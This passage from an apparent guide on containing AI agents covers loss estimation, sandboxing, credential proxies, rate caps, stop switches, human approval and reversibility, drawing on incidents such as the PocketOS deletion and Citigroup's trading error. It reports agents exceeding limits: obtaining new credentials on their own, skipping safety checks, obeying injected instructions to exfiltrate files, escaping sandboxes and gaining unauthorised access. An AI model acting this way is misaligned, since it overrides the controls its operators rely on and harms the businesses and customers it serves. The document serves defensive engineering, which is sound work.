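The last term ranges from 0, if the shop recovers all the money, to 1, if it recovers none. Suppose a fault makes the agent issue 1,800 wrong refunds an hour, or one every two seconds. Each is worth €40, someone stops the agent after 4 hours, and the shop recovers none of the money. The agent has then issued 7,200 wrong refunds, and the loss is 1,800 × 4 × €40 × 1 = €288,000.

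A clerk who needed five minutes for each refund could make the same mistake 48 times in those four hours, losing €1,920. The agent's loss is 150 times larger because it works 150 times faster. The slowness of the shop's staff once kept such errors small, and the shop has lost that protection, perhaps without ever having noticed it.

Because the terms multiply, halving any one of them halves the loss. The shop can cap the rate, stop the agent sooner, limit the size of each refund or find ways to get money back. The time until somebody stops the agent is probably the hardest term to estimate, because it starts at the first wrong refund, before anyone knows there is a problem. DigitalToday also quotes Noe Ramos of the software company Agiloft, who warns that autonomous systems sometimes fail quietly and at scale. The owner should therefore work out who would see the first sign of trouble, and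 when. If that is an accountant who reads the payment report every Monday, an estimate of four hours is far too low.

### When one call does all the damage

In the second line of the table, the agent deletes all 200,000 customer records with one call. Multiplying the first two terms of the formula gives the number of actions, which here is one, so neither a rate limit nor stopping the agent quickly reduces the loss. Railway's API limits customers on its Pro plan to 10,000 requests an hour, but deleting PocketOS's volume took one request.

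That leaves the harm the call would do and the share of that harm that would not be undone. The shop can reduce the first by giving the agent a credential that cannot delete records in bulk, and the second by making deletion reversible. These are the only factors worth working on, and the shop can see that without putting a price on a customer record.

The right calculation depends on the design of the tool. If the agent could delete only one record per call, at the same 1,800 calls an hour, it would need about 111 hours to delete them all. After four hours it would have deleted 7,200 records, or 3.6 per cent, and stopping it then would save the rest. A bulk command and a single-record command therefore belong on separate lines of the inventory, even if they are in the same program and share a name.

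### What the estimate leaves out

The formula assumes that every action costs the same and that the total rises in proportion to the number of actions, but this is often wrong. If the refunds drain the account on the day before wages are due, the last €40 does more harm than the first. If the account holds only €100,000 and the payment company refuses to pay out more, the loss stops there. Order prices also vary, and a fault that mainly affects expensive orders will cost more than an estimate based on the average price.

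Actions can also do more harm in combination. If an agent deletes a database that has a good backup, the shop may lose an afternoon restoring it, and deleting the backup alone may do almost no harm, but deleting both could end the business. An owner who lists only the worst single actions will miss this unless they also check which of those actions the same credential allows. Crane believed that Railway's design had turned the two deletions into one.

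Harm to other people is also hard to include in the estimate. The shop can add the cost of compensating customers to the cost per action, but the €288,000 covers only money that leaves the shop's own account.

The most serious weakness is that the owner can calculate losses only from routes on the list. If PocketOS had estimated the worst case for its domain token from the token's purpose, it would have predicted some broken web addresses. So €288,000 is the loss in one scenario, and the agent could cost the shop more.

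Testing can find some of the routes missing from the table. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* advises companies to simulate failures in realistic conditions before deployment, to learn how large the blast radius could be. The shop could give an engineer the agent's user account on a copy of its systems, with invented customers, and ask the engineer to do as much damage as possible in a day. If the engineer finds the payroll password, the shop can add it to the table. If the engineer finds nothing, there may still be routes that a longer test would uncover.

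The list also goes out of date. PocketOS's exposure grew when somebody saved a token in a file. The agent itself had not changed, so nobody would have had a reason to review it. An owner who repeats the search only when installing a new model will miss changes like this, so the search should also run on a schedule.

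## Restricting what an agent can reach

An inventory will often show that the agent can reach far more than it needs to. Under the security principle of least privilege, a program should have only the rights its job requires. Owners rarely achieve this, partly because people and ordinary programs leave most of their spare rights unused. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1 per cent of their permissions. It also cites a study of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, in which 99.8 per cent had more rights than they needed.

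One paper cites a test in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than the task needed in over 30 per cent of cases. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found in simulations that agents also switched to a more powerful tool after a weaker one had failed temporarily. Further training made this much rarer, but removing the more powerful tool rules it out.

### Boundaries around the program

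Programs depend on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files, start other programs and use the network. In a process sandbox, the owner lists the folders and network addresses the agent may use, and the kernel blocks access to anything else. The same limits apply to any program the agent starts.

A container gives the agent its own view of the files, running programs and network, so the agent normally can't see anything else on the machine. Containers and process sandboxes rely on the machine's own kernel, and a flaw in that kernel could let the agent out. A tool called gVisor reduces this risk by handling most of the container's requests itself, so that few reach the real kernel. A virtual machine goes further by running a separate kernel. An agent that took over that kernel would still have to break through the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine.

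The ratings in the table come from Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*.

| Boundary | What stands between agent and machine | Slowdown | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Rules enforced by the shared kernel | Very low | Low |
| Container | A separate view of the system, on the shared kernel | Low | Medium |
| Container with gVisor | A layer that handles most requests to the kernel | Medium to high | Medium |
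| Virtual machine | A separate kernel and a hypervisor | High | Medium to high |

How much a sandbox slows an agent down depends on the work. According to Anthropic, gVisor adds almost nothing to pure calculation but can make programs that constantly open and close files 10 to 200 times slower. Firecracker, a stripped-down virtual machine, can start in under 125 milliseconds, which hardly matters for a job that lasts an hour. But *Sandlock* (2026) points out that agents also run short pieces of code that finish in 50 milliseconds, and starting a virtual machine for each one could take longer than running the code. The paper's own process sandbox is intended to start in under 10 milliseconds.

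A strong boundary helps little if part of the agent runs outside it. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* explains that the sandbox built into Claude Code, the company's coding agent, covers only the commands the agent runs. The agent's file-editing tools and the add-on programs that connect it to other software run directly on the developer's machine. An owner who wants the agent to work unattended therefore needs a boundary around the whole agent, even if that boundary is only a process sandbox.

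### Files, destinations and credentials

A completely sealed agent would be useless, so the owner has to decide what it may reach. The simplest restriction on files is read-only access, which prevents changes but not disclosure. Anthropic lists ten kinds of file that can expose credentials even with read-only access, including settings files, cloud logins and private keys. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, offers a mode that lets it write files but not delete them. This protects against mistaken deletion, but the agent can still ruin a file by changing its contents.

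Outbound network controls block every destination except those on an approved list, called an allowlist. Traffic passes through a proxy, a relay program that checks each request and ideally runs outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that a sandbox needs both file and network controls, because an agent can send out any file it can read if its network access is unrestricted, and could escape the sandbox and regain network access if its file access is.

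Network controls take work to set up and maintain. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a guide from the security company Sophos, McKerchar observes that agents that do research or call new services cannot work within a tight allowlist, and that somebody has to update the list for every new integration. A simple proxy can check only where encrypted traffic is going. To check the contents, it has to decrypt them, which is harder to set up and can cause faults that are difficult to trace.

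Credentials are best kept outside the sandbox. The agent sends its request without the credential, and a proxy adds it on the way out. In *Tracekit Box* (2026), the agent's virtual machine holds only a placeholder. The proxy replaces it with the real credential for exactly specified destinations and removes the credential from any reply. If PocketOS had kept its tokens this way, its agent would have found no usable token in the unrelated file.

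The proxy can also limit what the credential can do. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026), by Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal of Microsoft, describes a year of running Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. The agent's tools receive a stand-in for the credential that works once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation. The proxy then attaches a short-lived credential to the request. If the agent copied the stand-in into a file or a report, nobody could use it afterwards.

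Microsoft adopted this design after an early test in which the agent's GitHub token expired. The agent read its own source code, worked out how to request a new token, asked a researcher to complete the login and saved the result for later use. It did this to finish its task, without any attacker's involvement, and it could do so because it had access to the mechanism for issuing credentials.

Keeping credentials away from an agent does not stop it from misusing the access they provide. In another of Microsoft's incidents, the agent had to complete five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third check, and the agent shut the machine down anyway because the situation resembled an earlier one in which doing so had been safe. The agent was authorized to shut machines down, so no credential control would have stopped it.

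### Three products and three kinds of user

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, is the fullest public account of these choices. It compares three products that run the same family of models inside different boundaries.

| Product | Boundary | What a failing agent can reach | What the user must be able to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai, when it runs code | Temporary gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | Files from that session | Nothing |
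| Claude Code | Process sandbox on the developer's machine, plus permission prompts | The developer's project folder | Computer commands |
| Cowork | Virtual machine on the user's machine | The folders the user has shared | Nothing |

The temporary container is the safest for the user, because the agent never touches the user's machine and its files disappear when the session ends. It is also the most limited, since the agent has no lasting workspace and can't reach the user's files.

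A coding agent needs access to a developer's files. Claude Code originally let the agent read freely but asked the developer before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Within weeks, developers were paying less attention to these permission prompts. Anthropic then added a process sandbox in which the agent can write inside the project folder without asking but has no network access by default. The number of prompts fell by 84 per cent, but this figure does not measure harm. Developers may read the remaining prompts more carefully, but Anthropic gives no evidence that they do.

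Cowork's users are mostly not programmers, so Anthropic put the agent in a virtual machine and kept the credentials in the host computer's password store. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and the product stopped working whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the part that plans and talks to the user outside, but still ran code inside. Anthropic says this had little effect on security. It also moved local add-on programs outside because they were hard to audit and some had to work with databases on the host. The virtual machine no longer isolates those programs, so administrators have to decide which to allow.

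Anthropic's rule is to match the strength of the isolation to how well the user can oversee the agent. A permission prompt protects users only if they can tell a dangerous command from a harmless one, as developers usually can. An office worker who sees a command that finds and deletes temporary files can't judge whether it is safe, and will either approve everything or stop using the product. In Haddon's terms, the prompt is an active measure, while a boundary without exceptions is passive and works for anyone. Developers lose more from such a boundary because they often have good reason to reach beyond it and can judge the risk.

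An agent needs a boundary even when its user is an expert. In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher, testing the company's defences, tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that looked routine but included a request to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts. Defences in the model work by detecting instructions that conflict with what the user wants, but here the user had supplied the instructions. Blocking the outgoing message or keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach would have protected them regardless of who typed the instructions. How much the owner relies on supervision, in addition to the boundary, should therefore depend on the user's expertise.

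### Where Anthropic's boundaries failed

Cowork's allowlist included the address of Anthropic's servers because Cowork has to reach the model running there. The same servers store files for every other Anthropic customer. An outsider reported that hidden instructions in a document could make Claude send a user's files to somebody else's account on those servers. The proxy let the files out because the address was on the allowlist, which is how the sandbox was designed to work.

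An owner who approves an address lets the agent use every function available there, through any account the agent can use. If a shop approves a file-sharing site so that its agent can download product photographs, the agent may also be able to upload the customer list to a stranger's account. Anthropic now treats each entry on an allowlist as granting capabilities. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) applies the same idea to the tools an owner connects to an agent. It recommends testing tools in combination, because an agent with one tool that reads private data and another that sends messages can disclose the data.

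The owner should therefore list what each approved destination can do, and restrict which account the agent can use and which operations it can perform there, as well as which address it can reach. Anthropic's fix does part of this by adding a proxy that passes only requests carrying the session's own token, so files can no longer go to another customer's account.

Anthropic's second lesson from the failure is to distrust home-made components. Its own proxy failed, while the hypervisors and gVisor did not. Standard components have withstood years of attacks on many companies' systems, whereas a new proxy has only been through its own tests. But Anthropic's fix was another home-made proxy, which runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork requests from those of any other customer. Microsoft argues for placing controls where the agent cannot inspect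 or change them, and an agent that gained full control of the virtual machine might be able to interfere with the new proxy.

Standard components can fail as well. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a sealed sandbox through a previously unknown flaw. A sound component can also fail if somebody sets it up wrongly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes tests at an outside company in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Somebody had left the internet connection open by mistake, so the models did not have to break through a boundary. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence.

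The third problem was that a working boundary also blocked monitoring. Many companies install software that monitors each computer for suspicious behaviour, but it registers Cowork's virtual machine as a single program and can't detect what the agent does inside. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. Isolation can therefore reduce the harm per action while increasing the time before somebody stops the agent. An owner who adopts a virtual machine should set it to send out its logs while the agent is working.

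### What the shop gains

The shop's agent needs to look up orders and record what it did, but it never needs to delete customer records. The shop can replace the agent's database password with one that permits only those two operations. The agent then cannot delete any of the 200,000 customer records, whatever it misunderstands and however often it tries. The new password does not give access to the payroll system, so the shop can also remove the payroll line from the inventory.

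An agent that has lost the right to delete records can still destroy data if it can overwrite them. One command that blanks every customer's name and address would do the same damage as a deletion. A safer design replaces database commands with two fixed tools, one that takes an order number and returns that order, and another that adds a note. McKerchar recommends such tools for a company's three to five most sensitive systems, although the agent can then no longer improvise when using those systems. The shop would also have to check for other routes, because Microsoft found that an action it had blocked in one tool was still possible through another.

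E-mail is harder to restrict, because the agent has to write to customers. The shop could let the tool reply only to the address on the order. Since the agent now sees one order at a time, it could no longer send the whole list to a stranger in one message, but it could still put one customer's details into a reply to another.

None of these restrictions would reduce the refund loss. Making 1,800 wrong refunds an hour for four hours would still cost the shop €288,000. A virtual machine wouldn't help, because the damage happens at the payment company, which the agent has to be allowed to reach. Moving the payment key to a proxy would prevent its theft, but the proxy would add the key to wrong refund requests as well as correct ones.

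### Choosing between narrower access and more supervision

Narrow access makes an agent less useful, and people abandon boundaries that get in their way. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) reports an informal survey of 68 users of coding agents, of whom only 26 currently ran them in a sandbox and 35 never had. The 33 who had used sandboxes most often complained about getting the network to work and having to set up all their tools again, with eight mentions each. Seven found it hard or slow to share files with the sandbox. Some respondents were the author's own contacts, and a third of all respondents worked in security, so sandboxes may be even rarer among other users.

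Owners who ignore such complaints may end up less safe. OpenAI warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work can drive people to tools with weaker oversight, and McKerchar has seen trial projects fail because the agents were too constrained to be useful. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes judging restrictions by the attacks they stop and also by how often they refuse legitimate requests, how much they burden users and how much delay they add. The shop could count the complaints its agent has to pass to an employee after losing a right.

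Supervision preserves the agent's abilities but takes up people's time. Microsoft's engineers observe that if every meaningful action needs approval, a person is still operating the system one click at a time. Under their current rule, the agent may read freely, needs approval before it changes anything and may not delete. The rule is easy to enforce, but it treats a disposable test machine like one that customers depend on. Microsoft is building a separate checker that would also consider the target and the evidence for the action, and calls this the least settled part of its design. Free reading can also expose private records to the agent. OpenAI notes that approving a message before it goes out does not undo the agent's access to the records it read while drafting.

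Zed, a code editor, combines the two approaches. Its agent starts in a sandbox and can request temporary wider access, stating what it wants and why. It can never request access to the folder where it could leave code that would later run outside the sandbox. This arrangement spares the developer most prompts, but the developer has to judge a reason the agent wrote.

The owner should make the choice separately for each right on the inventory. If the job rarely needs a right, the owner should remove it and have a person do that work, such as erasing a customer's data on request. If the job needs the right only occasionally and one mistake would be serious, approval makes sense, provided the approver understands the action. The shop's staff can tell whether a customer is owed money, but most couldn't assess a database command, so they should approve unusual refunds, and a fixed restriction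 should cover the database.

The shop can't remove the agent's right to issue routine refunds, because the job constantly requires them. Supervision can't keep up when something goes wrong, since reviewing 1,800 refunds an hour at one minute each would take 30 people.

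## Limiting how fast an error runs and stopping it

The shop's agent has to be able to pay refunds, but not 1,800 an hour. If the payment system accepts at most 100 refunds an hour, the loss formula gives 100 × 4 × €40 = €16,000 instead of €288,000. If somebody also stops the agent after one hour instead of four, the loss falls to €4,000, but that requires a way to notice the fault and halt the agent.

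### How a cap works

The simplest cap counts refunds and resets the count every hour, so an agent can use two hours' allowances in quick succession around the reset. If the cap is 100 refunds an hour, an agent that pays one every two seconds could pay 100 just before the reset and another 100 just after it, for a total of 200 in under seven minutes.

The token bucket algorithm avoids this. Suppose a bucket holds at most 20 tokens, which are counters unrelated to access tokens. Each refund uses one token, and the system adds a new one every 36 seconds, or 100 an hour, unless the bucket is full. When the bucket is empty, the system refuses refunds.

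The table shows what happens if the bucket is full when the agent starts requesting a wrong refund every two seconds.

| Seconds | Event | Refunds paid so far | Requests refused so far | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First wrong refund | 1 | 0 | 19 |
| 34 | Eighteenth wrong refund | 18 | 0 | 2 |
| 36 | A new token arrives, and a refund uses one | 19 | 0 | 2 |
| 40 | A refund uses the last token | 21 | 0 | 0 |
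| 42 | First refusal | 21 | 1 | 0 |
| 72 | A new token arrives, and a refund uses it | 22 | 15 | 0 |
| 108 | A new token arrives, and a refund uses it | 23 | 32 | 0 |

From then on, only one request in 18 succeeds. The agent can pay at most 20 + 100*t* refunds in *t* hours. The bucket's size allows for a short rush, such as 20 customers complaining at once about a late delivery, while the refill rate determines the loss from a long fault. The figures of €16,000 and €4,000 leave out the first 20 tokens, which can add at most €800 to the loss.

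A cap on the number of refunds doesn't limit their value. If the fault affected orders worth €400 each, 400 wrong refunds would cost €160,000. The shop can add a second bucket that counts euros, so that a €40 refund uses 40 tokens. It can also refuse any single refund above a fixed amount.

An hourly cap does not help much if nobody notices the fault. An agent limited to 100 refunds an hour could still issue 6,000 refunds, worth €240,000, between 8 p.m. on Friday and 8 a.m. on Monday. An additional cap of 400 refunds a day would reduce this to €64,000, because the period includes parts of four calendar days.

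Agents also cost money to run, since model providers charge for the text a model reads and writes. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) lists 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets, collected from the public issue trackers of 21 software projects. Retry loops, in which an agent keeps repeating a failed step, were the largest group in the paper's wider catalogue, making up 27 of its 110 entries. The largest reported loss was only about $2,150. Khan searched specifically for such failures, so the catalogue can't show how common they are.

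Many spending limits count the cost of a call only after the agent has made it, so the agent can overshoot them. Checking beforehand requires estimating the cost. Khan's own tool by default sets aside four to six times the actual cost, which is safe but can tie up money for owners who pay in advance.

### Setting a cap and sharing it

An owner should base a cap on the busiest normal period. Suppose the shop pays 10 refunds in an average hour but paid 50 in its busiest hour, after Christmas. A cap of 20, twice the average, would delay refunds to real customers whenever the shop was busy. A cap of 100, twice the peak, leaves room for growth and still blocks about 17 of every 18 refunds in the runaway case. If the shop chose 500 to avoid ever blocking a customer, the four-hour loss would be €80,000.

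If the shop ran 18 copies of the agent, each with its own cap of 100 refunds an hour, together they could pay 1,800 an hour, and the possible loss would be back at €288,000. A shared cap on the payment account prevents this, however many copies are running. Individual caps are still useful because without them one faulty copy could use up the shared allowance and leave the others unable to work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same idea to model usage, with one token bucket for all agents that share a key.

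The shared counter must let only one agent at a time check and change it. Otherwise two agents can both see that one refund is left and both pay it. When Khan had parallel agents draw on a shared budget, they overspent in all 30 runs without this protection and never overspent with a properly locked counter.

### How much each control stopped at Citigroup

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's international brokerage in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index instead of the field for dollars. This created a basket of orders worth $444 billion. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, later fined the brokerage £27.8 million, and its *Final Notice* (2024) describes what happened to the orders.

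| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader creates the basket | 349 | $444bn |
| Fixed limits block orders before they reach the trading system | 58 | $248bn |
| The trading system rejects orders because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7bn |
| Automatic controls suspend orders during trading | 242 | $163bn |
| Orders remain free to trade until the trader cancels them | 42 | $24.6bn |

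(The last four values fall about $1.4 billion short of the total, probably because of shares already sold.)

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake, about 0.3 per cent of the basket, and lost $48 million. The controls prevented a far larger loss, but the first of them should have stopped the whole basket. The main fixed limit was $2 billion per order, 34 times the total the trader had meant to sell. Because the limit applied to each order separately, 349 orders just below it could have totalled almost $700 billion.

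According to the FCA, the main gap was the lack of a fixed limit on the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013. After the error, the firm added a basket limit of $4 billion for the European desk and cut the limit per order to $250 million. The basket limit would stop a repeat of this mistake, but it would still allow a basket 60 times the intended size.

The trader had chosen a program that spreads sales over the day to get close to the average price, and this also acted as a rate limit on the error. In the 14 minutes before the trader cancelled the orders, the program sold less than 1 per cent of the $189 billion it had received.

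The warnings worked much less well. A pop-up listed 711 of them but showed only the first 18, and the trader overrode all the optional ones without scrolling down. The monitoring desk did not pass on 284 alerts about large orders, and its staff called other desks and checked the news to find out why markets were falling. The trader was the first to notice the error, 11 minutes after placing the order, and needed several attempts to cancel it. Another monitoring team sent an e-mail about the problem 20 minutes after that.

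### Knight Capital's unconnected limits

The American broker Knight Capital had limits that did not stop anything. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports that a technician had installed new software on only seven of the eight servers that sent orders to the market. On 1 August 2012, a signal meant for the new software reached the eighth server and activated code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code had used a counter to determine when an order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the code.

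The server therefore kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

The unexplained trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the account to anything that could stop the orders. The main risk-monitoring tool depended on people watching it, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error. The e-mails were not designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

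Knight had no rule for when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers looked for the cause while the server kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new software from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which activated the old code on those servers too. An owner should stop a runaway agent first and look for the cause afterwards, because a repair based on a wrong guess can make the damage grow faster.

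The SEC also noted that Knight had no check comparing orders leaving its system with orders entering it. Such a check can detect a fault without identifying its cause. The shop could compare refunds paid with complaints received, which might reveal errors too slow to reach the cap. For example, on a normal day, 40 unjustified refunds an hour would not push the total past a limit of 100, but they would cost €1,600 an hour.

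The Knight and Citigroup cases show in detail what each control did once an error had begun. They aren't evidence of how often such controls work, because regulators investigate the cases in which controls failed.

### Slowing a single command at Amazon

A cap on the number of commands would not have helped Amazon's cloud business, AWS, on 28 February 2017, because a single command did all the damage, as at PocketOS. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* explains that an employee trying to remove a few servers from S3, its storage service, mistyped part of the command and removed so many that two central parts of S3 needed a complete restart. S3 took more than four hours to recover, and services that depended on it also failed.

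AWS changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to block any removal that would take a part of the system below the minimum capacity it needs. Slower removal gives people time to interrupt a mistaken command, while the minimum applies even if nobody is watching. An owner who has to give an agent a bulk command can limit it in the same ways. For instance, a tool for clearing out old files could remove 50 a minute and always leave the latest version of each.

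For the first two hours, AWS also could not update its public status page, because the software for updating it relied on S3. An agent's owner should make sure the alarms and the stop switch do not depend on any system the agent could disable.

### Breakers, stop switches and what they leave behind

A circuit breaker halts an agent automatically when a set condition occurs, while a kill switch lets a person halt it. In the token-bucket example, a breaker set to trip after 50 refused requests would stop the agent after 146 seconds, by which time it would have paid 24 refunds worth €960. If the refusals only alerted an employee who took an hour to respond, the loss would be the €4,000 calculated above. The breaker reduces the loss when there is a real fault, but it would also stop the agent during a rush of genuine complaints.

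Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a breaker of this kind. In auto mode, a second model checks risky actions and can block them. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the product stops the agent and asks the user what to do, or ends the run if the agent is unattended. *SPOQ* (2026), which deals with teams of coding agents, recommends a more gradual limit on spending, with a warning at 80 per cent of the budget, a slowdown at 90 per cent and a halt at 100 per cent. The early warning gives the owner time to raise the limit if the work is legitimate.

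Stopping the agent may not stop everything it started. OpenAI warns that ending a task can leave its credentials valid, and that withdrawing the credentials does not stop work already under way, so staff need to be able to do both. Similarly, if the payment system queued excess refunds instead of rejecting them, 6,800 wrong refunds would be waiting after four hours, and the system would keep paying them for another 68 hours even with the agent switched off.

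The European Union's AI Act requires that a system can "come to a halt in a safe state". *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that whether an agent has reached such a state depends on which part somebody stopped and what they preserved. It adds that communication between agents may also need to be stopped. In a July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents communicated through a shared store of software components that they were only supposed to read.

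Even the stop functions built into software for creating agents can be unreliable. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used packages. Five let the owner require approval before an action, and in all five, another action planned for the same step could go ahead while the first was waiting. For example, while a refund awaited approval, the agent might e-mail the customer that the money was on its way, and rejecting the refund would not recall the e-mail.

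In all six packages, some actions could still take effect after the software had reported the task as cancelled. Two also repeated a completed action when the task resumed. In Khan's tests with live models, an action occurred during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs, but the tasks were designed to make this possible. On more natural tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so the problem is probably rarer in everyday use.

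If the agent is stopped during a refund, the money may already have reached the customer without the refund appearing in the shop's records. If the agent then resumed from those records, it could pay the customer again. The shop can prevent this by giving each refund a unique number and having the payment system reject any number it has already processed. Khan's proposed repair includes the same protection in a gate outside the agent's software that every action has to pass through. The gate adds about a millisecond per action but fails if the agent can bypass it.

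OpenAI recommends deciding in advance what must happen before a stopped agent can resume. The shop might require an employee to compare the shop's records with the payment company's and find the cause of the fault. Stopping the agent also saves more money if payouts go out after a delay, because staff can cancel those still pending.

Somebody also has to be willing to press the switch. At the shop, any employee on duty could be allowed to press it, since a false alarm only makes some customers wait for their money. Stopping an agent that runs part of a hospital or a power grid could itself cause harm, so before anyone uses the switch, the agent's owner needs a way to keep essential work going without it.

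### How well people catch bad actions

Asking a person to approve each action might reduce the need for caps and breakers, depending on how many dangerous actions the person catches. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that users of Claude Code approved about 93 per cent of permission prompts, while its automated check caught about 83 per cent of overeager actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user wanted. These figures measure different things. Most of the prompts were probably for harmless actions, so the approval rate doesn't measure how many dangerous ones people missed.

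The 83 per cent also comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 91 per cent. The check wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions. Anthropic describes it as better than having no approval, but not a replacement for careful human review where the stakes are high.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later experiment that compared people directly with the automated check. In it, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 per cent of these commands, while the automated check blocked 89 per cent. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, a decline known as approval fatigue.

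The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a randomised study in which participants who reviewed prompts in the ordinary way refused about 60 per cent of the overreaching actions they saw, approving 96 of 238. The difference between the two studies suggests that the setting matters a great deal, but even a 60 per cent refusal rate is too low for human approval to be the only safeguard.

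Asking for approval more often can make reviewers less careful. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a reviewer will read each of five requests carefully but will probably approve the three-hundredth out of habit. Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files.

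Asking users fewer, more meaningful questions may work better. Anthropic found that users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code proposed but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Some of those plan rejections must have been about the plan's quality rather than its safety, but they show that people were reading. Experienced users tend to approve more actions automatically and interrupt the agent more often when it goes wrong. Interrupting depends on someone noticing the problem in time, which is hard when an agent works fast or several run at once.

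An automated check doesn't tire, but it cannot replace a cap. If a check missed 17 per cent of the shop's wrong refunds, as Anthropic's did with overeager coding actions, it would let through 306 an hour. After four hours the shop would have lost about €49,000, three times as much as with the cap alone. The real loss could be much larger, because a check that misses one wrong refund will probably miss others like it. The shop should use a check to reduce errors, ask staff about rare or unusually large refunds, and rely on the cap to limit the total loss.

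### Surges, retries and false alarms

Every cap will sometimes block legitimate work. If the shop recalled a faulty product and 500 customers asked for refunds at once, the last would wait almost five hours. That delay is a small harm compared with the damage a runaway agent could do. The shop could shorten it by raising the cap for the day, but the greater danger is that nobody would lower the cap again.

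A temporary increase in a limit should expire automatically. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a share after the price had moved by 5 per cent. Staff raised the threshold to 15 per cent in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it for over two years. The higher threshold was still in place during Citigroup's trading error, and the control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. The FCA concluded that the old threshold would have stopped more.

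Refusals can also create more work. In a retry storm, programs repeat failed requests so often that the system can no longer complete any of them. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes one during an outage in October 2025. After a database failure, the software that manages AWS's servers had to re-establish contact with a very large number of them. Its attempts timed out before they could finish, and each failure added another to the queue. Engineers got the software working again by limiting new requests and restarting parts of the system. The limits also turned away legitimate customers, and AWS did not fully remove them until the afternoon.

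An automatic safeguard made the same outage worse. Tests wrongly showed that some equipment was faulty, so the system took working capacity out of service. Engineers had to turn the safeguard off. AWS then decided to add a rate limit to the safeguard, restricting how much capacity it could remove.

An agent that receives only an error message may retry immediately, and each attempt adds to the cost of running the model. The refund tool should instead report that the agent has reached the cap and when it may try again, with a longer wait after each refusal. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also recommends rejecting new tasks when a queue is full instead of letting the queue grow. If the shop's agent can also issue vouchers, it may respond to a refused refund by sending a voucher for the same amount, so the cap in euros has to cover both.

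## Making an agent's actions reversible

With refunds capped at 100 an hour and the agent stopped after one hour, the shop still loses €4,000 if it recovers none of the money. The last term in the loss formula is the share of the harm that nobody undoes, which the shop can reduce by changing how its agent's refunds, deletions and messages take effect.

### Restoring and compensating

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for reversing an action exactly. A complete saved copy of the earlier state must exist. Whoever undoes the action must already have the authority to restore that copy without another person's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change.

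A saved copy is therefore not enough by itself. Railway had one after the PocketOS deletion, but Crane could not restore it himself, and the recovery came too late for the rental firms' customers.

A compensating action offsets an earlier action without restoring the exact prior state. If the shop refunds the wrong customer and the customer returns the money, the shop's balance is right again, but an employee has spent time on the mistake and the customer has had an awkward conversation. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) gives the examples of sending a correction after a mistaken e-mail and cancelling a ticket for a fee.

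The difference between restoring the earlier state and compensating for an action can be too small to matter. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent created a database table and the researchers then removed it, which left behind an empty table that the database had added for its own use. But an "undo" button may do either, and an owner who assumes that it restores everything may find out too late that it only compensates.

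### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have in each. The last column of the table applies the classes to the shop.

| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested rule | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing changed | Act freely | Look up an order |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved state that no outsider has seen change | Act, then notify | Edit an unpublished product description that has a saved earlier version |
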